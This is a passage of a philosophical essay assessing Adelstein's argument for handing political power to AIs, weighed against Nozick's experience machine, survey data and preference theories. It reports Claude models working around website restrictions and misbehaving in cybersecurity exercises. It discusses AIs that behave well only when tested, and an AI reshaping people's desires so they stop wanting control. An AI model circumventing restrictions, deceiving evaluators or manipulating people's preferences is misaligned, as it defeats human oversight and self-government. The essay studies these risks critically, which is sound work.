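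Adelstein doesn't recommend that gamble. He thinks that before people hand over most critical decisions, they should have strong evidence that the AIs aren't secretly scheming. The AIs should also be far more intelligent than humans, good at philosophy, open to changing their values, and coherent enough to keep stable preferences until they find good reasons to revise them. They should first prove themselves on lower-stakes work, such as running a company, and then make decisions jointly with humans for a period. He suggests that governments might require leading AIs from different developers to agree on a plan, to prevent one company or government from capturing the process.

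### Disenfranchising humans

One objection to a handoff is that it takes away humanity's say. Adelstein replies that refusing a handoff could disenfranchise far more beings. He expects almost everyone in the future to be digital, and if digital minds greatly outnumber humans, humans can keep control only by excluding them from political power. If AIs had political rights, ordinary liberal principles would eventually lead to a handoff.

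This is a serious point about a world that already contains vast numbers of digital minds. It has less force before they exist, because a human government could limit how many people create, and minds that never exist aren't disenfranchised. A total utilitarian would still regret the missing happy lives, but that regret isn't about disenfranchisement. Giving digital minds votes also wouldn't guarantee that wise ones rule, because the argument from fairness applies to any digital mind with interests, including those that govern badly, which the argument from competence doesn't cover.

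Adelstein next questions whether a say in government has value of its own. He notes that societies deny children the vote, leave most decisions to elected representatives, and don't ask uninformed voters which cancer treatments to develop. He finds it plausible that democratic participation has only instrumental value, much as Arneson holds. These examples support him only partly, because children eventually get the vote and voters can dismiss their representatives, whereas under a permanent handoff humans could neither regain their say nor dismiss the AIs.

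His last reply is that even if human participation has intrinsic value, the number of beings who would benefit from a handoff outweighs it. He cites Bostrom's estimate that there could be a quadrillion times more digital minds than humans, though he tells readers not to take it too literally. A handoff would therefore, he argues, greatly benefit in expectation at least billions of beings for each human it disenfranchised. He thinks taking away one person's vote would be worth it if that prevented a war that would destroy a continent.

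These are separate arguments, and someone can accept either without the other. Let *N* be the number of humans who lose their say, *v* the intrinsic loss to each, *M* the number of digital minds, and *g* the average gain to each from better decisions. Leaving aside any other effects on humans, a handoff is an improvement if

*M* × *g* > *N* × *v*.

If participation is purely instrumental, *v* is zero and any gain is enough, even in a small population. If *v* is above zero, the gain each digital mind needs depends on how many there are per human. With a quadrillion per human, each needs to gain only a quadrillionth of what each human loses. With ten, each needs to gain a tenth as much, and with none the argument no longer applies. The argument also works only for people willing to add up small benefits to many and weigh the total against a large loss to a few. Someone who regards self-government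 as a right might give way to prevent a war but still refuse to surrender it permanently for a large total of small benefits.

Adelstein also offers a compromise in which humans keep full control of the solar system and a large share of resources, while AIs decide how to use the rest of the cosmos. It resembles Shulman and Bostrom's proposal to give digital minds 99.99% of resources, except that humans would keep a territory to govern as well as wealth. Few people have plans for distant galaxies, so most might give up little that they want. Adelstein admits that humans could go on making serious moral errors within their territory, but he accepts this for the sake of a deal. Much stronger AIs would still have to choose to honour the deal, so humans would govern themselves at home but have no independent means of defending their self-rule.

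### Welfarist reasons to keep humans in control

Someone who gives human power no intrinsic value can still want to keep it as insurance. Hendrycks's worry that utilitarians might gamble humanity away is weaker if the gamble is bad by utilitarian standards, and there are several reasons to think it would be.

One problem is that it is hard to check whether an AI is fit to rule. An AI might behave well because it has good values or because it expects a test, and the two can look the same from outside. Adelstein hopes that a long record of good behaviour and better tools for reading AIs' motives will resolve this, and remarks that in 500 years people will either know whether they have solved alignment or be dead. But survival would show only that the AIs hadn't killed everyone, and they might still neglect people once nobody could correct them.

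An AI's moral judgment is harder to check than its loyalty. An amateur can tell that Magnus Carlsen is better at chess because he wins. Adelstein suggests surveying philosophers and designing tests of philosophical skill, but philosophers disagree about questions as basic as whether creating happy people is good, so there are no agreed answers to mark the tests against. Forethought's account of an interview with Adelstein also lists the difficulty of recognising an AI that was better than any human at philosophy.

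Handing power to AIs might also make mistakes permanent. Adelstein replies that human rule can lock in bad institutions too, and that it isn't obvious why power in human hands that may pass to AIs is safer than the reverse. But humans who still control the AIs can hand over power later, while humans who have handed it to much more capable AIs can take it back only if the AIs let them. Adelstein proposes making an early handoff reversible by law, perhaps through something like a constitutional convention. That would help while humans could still enforce the law, though it would also let less capable humans veto the AIs' decisions again.

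*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that humanity could lose its influence over the economy, government and culture through small steps, without hostile AIs or a sudden leap in their abilities. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and companies need workers and customers. People can therefore bargain, strike or leave, which gives even selfish rulers and owners reasons to keep them reasonably content. As AIs replace people in these roles, those reasons weaken. This can happen without anyone intending it, because each employer or ministry that switches to AI may only be keeping up with its competitors.

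A hedonist can accept all of this argument because it is about results. It extends Mill's warning that rulers overlook people who have no voice, adding that rulers may also stop needing those people. The critique *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes that such scenarios assume AI will keep advancing without interruption while humans lose power. That assumption could fail if, for example, impoverished customers stopped buying or angry voters restricted the technology. But the loss of leverage would be a problem even if progress were slow, as long as AIs eventually did most of the work.

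Adelstein acknowledges that one version of the handoff he wants would resemble gradual disempowerment. He says the core difference is that power would pass to morally scrupulous AIs rather than to short-sighted profit-maximizers. In either case, humans would have given up their leverage, so their welfare would depend on the AIs' character.

### How well AIs behave now

Adelstein is optimistic about that character partly because he thinks AIs are "already nicer, friendlier, and more reflective than people". This is often plausible in conversation, but AIs' record when acting on their own is less reassuring.

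Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases in which the company's Claude models acted improperly on real websites, including by working around restrictions. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company nevertheless cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. After more serious incidents in cybersecurity exercises, Anthropic called the models' behaviour misaligned but narrow. The models kept to the exercises, sometimes tried to stop, and never tried to hide what they had done. In other research, Anthropic has documented AIs acting against users' instructions in tests and reported substantial progress on some earlier failures.

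A ruler needs both to be kind in conversation and to respect limits while pursuing a goal, and these are different traits. These reports don't show that AIs behave worse than people, because they don't compare the models with humans in the same position, and employees get around restrictions too.

Adelstein would not hand power to today's models. He says Claude isn't coherent enough to be president, but suspects that if it were, he would generally prefer its decisions to those of most presidents. He also expects that even if AIs never solve ethics, high-stakes decisions by "some upgraded version of Claude" would be better than human ones. The incidents of 2026 count most directly against this last claim. He says a full handoff would eventually put AIs in control of the legal system. If they worked around restrictions there, those restrictions could be the ones that protect people.

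## The experience machine and the wish to stay in charge

If AIs kept to every restriction and governed as well as Adelstein hopes, a hedonist would see no loss in human disempowerment unless it made somebody feel worse. Nozick designed his experience machine to show that feelings aren't all that matters, and the lesser-known machines he described alongside it are more like a benevolent AI government.

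### Nozick's three machines

In *The Experience Machine*, a passage in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) asked readers to imagine a device that could give them any experience they wanted. Its users float in a tank with electrodes on their brains, and it seems to them that they are writing a great novel or making a friend. They pick two years of experiences from a large library, come out briefly, and pick the next two. While inside, they don't know they are in a tank. Everyone else can plug in too, so nobody has to stay outside to look after others. If only experiences mattered, we would have no reason to refuse, but Nozick thought we would refuse.

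Nozick gave three reasons for not plugging into the machine. People want to do certain things, not just experience doing them. They also want to be a certain sort of person, whereas someone who has spent years in the tank is an "indeterminate blob", neither brave nor kind. Finally, they want contact with a reality deeper than anything humans have made.

Nozick then imagined machines that would supply what the experience machine lacks. A transformation machine would turn its users into the sort of people they would like to be. He was sure that nobody would use it and then enter the experience machine, so something must matter besides experiences and character. He thought that perhaps people want to make a difference in the world, so he imagined a result machine that would produce any result its user would have produced and add the user's contribution to any joint activity. The machines' "living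 of our lives for us" still disturbed him. He suggested that people want to live actively, in contact with reality, which no machine can do for them.

The result machine is the closest of the three to an AI that secures human welfare. A user of the experience machine falsely believes she has cured a disease, while under the result machine or a benevolent AI government the patients really recover. If an AI worked out how every citizen would have voted and then carried out the result, the decision would reflect each citizen's view, but no citizen would have decided anything. An AI that governed better than people would have done goes further, because it also replaces the mistakes they would have made with better decisions. Someone who objects to either arrangement can object only to who produced the outcomes, not to the outcomes themselves.

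Nozick set aside the details of the result machine, and refusing it is much less obviously right than refusing the experience machine. Most people would press a button that ended malaria, and a scientist who held it back for a year so that she could find the cure herself would seem very vain. The wish to do something personally is stronger for raising a child or writing a novel, where the doing is much of the point. Much of the dispute about AI rule is over whether governing is more like raising a child or more like ending malaria.

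### What people choose

Most philosophers side with Nozick about the experience machine. In the 2020 survey reported in PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 1,642 philosophers said whether they would enter it. About 77% accepted or leaned towards "no" and 13% towards "yes". The organizers say in PhilPapers' *Editors' thoughts* that perhaps they should have asked whether entering would be rational, and that they left respondents to fill in the details. The results therefore don't distinguish a philosopher who would stay out for her children's sake from one who thinks life in the machine would be bad for her.

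The philosopher Felipe De Brigard (2010) reversed the question by asking undergraduates whether they would want to unplug if they learned that their whole life so far had taken place in an experience machine. The Chronicle of Higher Education reported that 54% chose reality when told nothing about their real lives, 13% when told they were really inmates of a maximum-security prison, and 50% when told they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco. De Brigard concluded that people are attached to the life they know, whether or not it is real.

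*Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers, 2018) reports that each version went to only 24 students, so the difference between the unknown life and the one in Monaco is a single student. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* gives only the 13% figure when it summarizes De Brigard's findings, which makes the reversal look far more dramatic than it was. Someone can prefer a pleasant illusion to prison and still care a good deal about reality.

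De Brigard also didn't test Nozick's original question for comparison. Weijers (2014), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, put that question to first-year university students, and 66 out of 79 preferred reality. He then tried to write a less biased version. In it a stranger, Boris, learns that he has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and that nearly all his best experiences happened in the machine. Boris must choose one or the other for good. About 55% of the 77 students who answered thought the machine would be best for him.

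That is a swing of about 40 percentage points, which Weijers breaks down in later slides. Rewording the story to remove irrelevant worries accounted for 16 points, choosing for a stranger instead of oneself for 12, and splitting Boris's past between the two lives for another 12. Only the last change directly neutralizes the status quo, though choosing for a stranger may also loosen people's attachment to their own lives. Status quo bias is therefore real here, but even if it accounts for both of those effects, it explains at most 24 of the 40 points, or about 60%.

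Newer surveys suggest that refusal also depends on what else people think they would lose. Weijers asked 140 American adults about a machine offering a much more enjoyable life, and 42% thought that accepting would be best for them. When he told another 101 that their family and friends had all gone into machines too, 68% thought so. Hindriks and Douven (2018), in *Nozick's experience machine*, compared the machine with less disruptive offers. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that 29% of their participants accepted the machine and 53% accepted a pill that would give them pleasant experiences. But the pill changes only how people feel, not how they perceive the world, so it doesn't test attachment to reality.

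### The hedonist reply

Hedonists use such findings to argue that people's refusal to enter the machine is poor evidence about wellbeing. *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (Rowland 2017) lists Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer among the philosophers who make this argument, citing their book *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014). They argue that people refuse partly because of biases such as attachment to the status quo, fear that the machine might break, and reluctance to abandon others. *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard 2025) adds risk aversion, and points out that users of virtual worlds such as Second Life already find meaning and fulfilment there.

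The same reply would apply to AI rule. People who dislike the idea of losing control have only known a world run by humans. If they had grown up under kindly AIs, they might find a proposal to put politicians back in charge just as alarming.

But bias doesn't explain all of these responses. If De Brigard's students had cared only about keeping the life they knew, most of those who knew nothing about their real lives would have stayed in the machine, but just over half chose to leave. Rowland also points out that Weijers made the machine life far more enjoyable than the real one. Someone who thinks that reality matters, but that pleasure matters more, could still tell Boris to choose the machine.

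Rowland therefore changed the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way, and put it to 81 people online. Seventy-three chose the real life. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it a serious mistake that participants couldn't answer that the two lives were equally good, which is what a hedonist should think. Rowland had partly anticipated this by asking people to explain their choices. Only one of the 73 said it made no difference, and indifferent people should have split about evenly between the two lives.

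A forced choice between equally happy lives shows which life people prefer, but not how strongly they prefer it. Someone who thought a lifetime's contact with reality was worth only as much as one pleasant afternoon would still choose reality. Rowland's and Weijers's results together suggest that most people give reality some weight and that many would trade it for enough enjoyment. People might also value human control but be willing to give it up for enough enjoyment.

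According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, De Lazari-Radek and Singer also argue that moral judgments distort comparisons of equally happy lives, because a real novelist or scientist, unlike a person in a tank, gives something to the world. Rowland told participants to ignore effects on other people, but people often disregard such instructions. Nozick's result machine would make a better test, since the world would receive the contribution whether or not the person did the work, but none of these experimenters offered it to anyone. Their results are mostly about illusion, so they leave open how much people care about acting and deciding when nobody is deceiving them.

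### The price of being in charge

Preference utilitarians don't need to explain away the refusals. On their view, people who want to act and decide are worse off if they lose control, even if they never feel the loss. But this view also implies that people who want to live in the tank would be better off there, which many critics of the machine find hard to accept. Nozick wouldn't have welcomed this support, because he wrote in a 1989 book that a connection to reality matters "whether or not we desire it", and that this is why we desire it.

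Economists have measured how much people want to decide. In an experiment reported in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) gave one participant, the principal, the right to run a project that paid both her and another participant, the agent. Whoever ran the project chose between two versions, the first at least as good for the principal as the second, and the second at least as good for the agent as the first. That person also paid for effort, which determined the chance of success. The principal had to name the lowest effort by the agent for which she would hand over the project.

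At that level, she should be indifferent between keeping the decision and delegating it. Either way she faces a lottery, with known prizes and known odds. In the second part of the experiment, the principals put a cash value on the same two lotteries, presented as plain gambles with no mention of who had made the choices. If being in charge is worth something in itself to the principal, then

value of the lottery under her control + value of being in charge = value of the lottery under delegation.

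Bartling and colleagues found that principals were willing to delegate a decision only if the resulting gamble was worth, on average, 16.7% more to them than the one they could get by deciding themselves. Most participants showed this premium, and it appeared in all ten versions of the game. It grew with the stakes. It was also larger when the agent's interests were closer to the principal's, so the wish to decide doesn't seem to be just distrust, and people might keep it even if AIs shared their goals.

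Bartling and colleagues use "intrinsic value" to mean that people want decision rights for their own sake. This doesn't show that such rights are good in themselves, but a preference utilitarian only needs people to want them. The principals held the decision right from the start, so attachment to the status quo might account for part of the premium. The premium is also fairly small. If it carried over to AI, people would get more of what they want by delegating whenever an AI's decisions were worth over a sixth more to them than their own. The principals were also making decisions for a whole project, which is very different from casting one vote among millions.

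### Changing what people want

An AI trying to satisfy people's desire for control could give them control or remove the desire. Removing the desire might be much easier, and it wouldn't require drugs or brain surgery. Schools could present politics as a tedious chore of earlier centuries, and petitions could gradually become more tiresome to file. After two generations, perhaps nobody would want a vote. On the simplest preference view, that world would be as good as one in which everybody wanted a vote and had one. Shulman and Bostrom's digital minds with easily satisfied wishes raise a similar problem, but here the AI would be altering people who already wanted something else. It would in effect be using Nozick's transformation machine on them without asking what sort of people they wished to become.

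Preference theorists can try to block this by counting what people would want if they knew all the relevant facts. Someone brought up to find politics dull might want a say after learning what earlier generations did with theirs. But it is hard to inform such people without also influencing them. Their choice might depend on which facts they heard first, and under AI rule the AI would probably supply them. Informed people might also decide that AIs govern better and that politics really is dull, in which case counting informed preferences wouldn't protect human control. The earlier objection that people benefit only from getting what they actually want also applies here.

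Another repair counts the preferences people had before the AI changed them. This gives the right answer for an adult whom an AI talks out of caring about self-government. But people also change their minds for good reasons, so the rule would have to separate improper changes from ordinary education and experience. A man who wanted at twenty to die for his country isn't worse off at fifty because he didn't. The rule also doesn't help with children born under AI rule, who have no earlier preferences to count. An earlier generation may have wanted humans to stay in charge, but if every generation is the same size and each person's wishes count equally, that generation will make up only one-eleventh of everyone concerned after ten more generations.

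In these cases, the way the AI changes people seems wrong. A preference theorist could respond by counting only desires that people formed freely, without manipulation. This is probably the most promising repair, but the theorist must then explain why free formation matters without appealing only to people's wish for it, since an AI could remove that wish too. A theorist who says that forming their own desires is good for people whether or not they want to has moved a long way towards an objective-list view.

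### How far the objection reaches

Nozick's argument is about hedonism and other theories on which only a person's mental states affect wellbeing, so it doesn't refute welfarism. A welfarist who holds an objective-list view can say that acting for oneself is part of a good life, and that the person in the machine is badly off however happy she feels. Of the 967 philosophers who answered the PhilPapers survey's question about wellbeing, about 53% accepted or leaned towards an objective list, 19% towards a preference view and 13% towards hedonism. Most of them could agree with everything Nozick wrote about the machine and still judge outcomes only by how well people fare.

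The test case also lacks most of what makes the tank repellent. People living under benevolent AIs have real friends, raise real children and can be brave or kind. They also know who governs them. They would be deceived if the AIs kept a sham parliament and let citizens believe it made the decisions. Nozick's 1989 book describes a similarly deceived man, who is contented although his friends only pretend to admire his art and his children secretly detest him. Such deception would be a reason for AIs to rule openly rather than to give up ruling.

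What the people in the test case lack is any part in steering civilization, and each person's part in that is tiny already. If eight billion people shared the power equally, each would hold one eight-billionth of it. Suppose that power is good for its holder in proportion to its amount, so that complete control of humanity's future would add *V* to one person's wellbeing. Humanity's total loss from disempowerment would then be

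8,000,000,000 × (*V* / 8,000,000,000) = *V*.

The value of self-government can't depend only on how much each person influences the result. If it did, the total loss when power is taken away would be the same however many people had shared it. Humanity would lose exactly as much from the end of a world democracy as a single tyrant would lose from being deposed, and each of eight billion people would lose too little to care about. Hardly anyone who values self-government would accept this.

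A better account is that people value taking part in something they do together. One singer in a choir of two hundred barely affects the sound. If she stayed at home and a result machine added her voice, the audience would hear no difference, but she wouldn't have sung. Voting, arguing and serving on juries might be good for people in this way even when no single contribution changes the outcome. This would explain how citizens could lose something important under AI rule even if they kept full control of their own lives.

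It would also be a loss only to people who had been taking part, and most people in history never did. A peasant in Ming China had no more say than anyone in the test case, and gained nothing obvious from having a human emperor. Unlike the people in the test case, though, she had the chance that her descendants would someday have a say.
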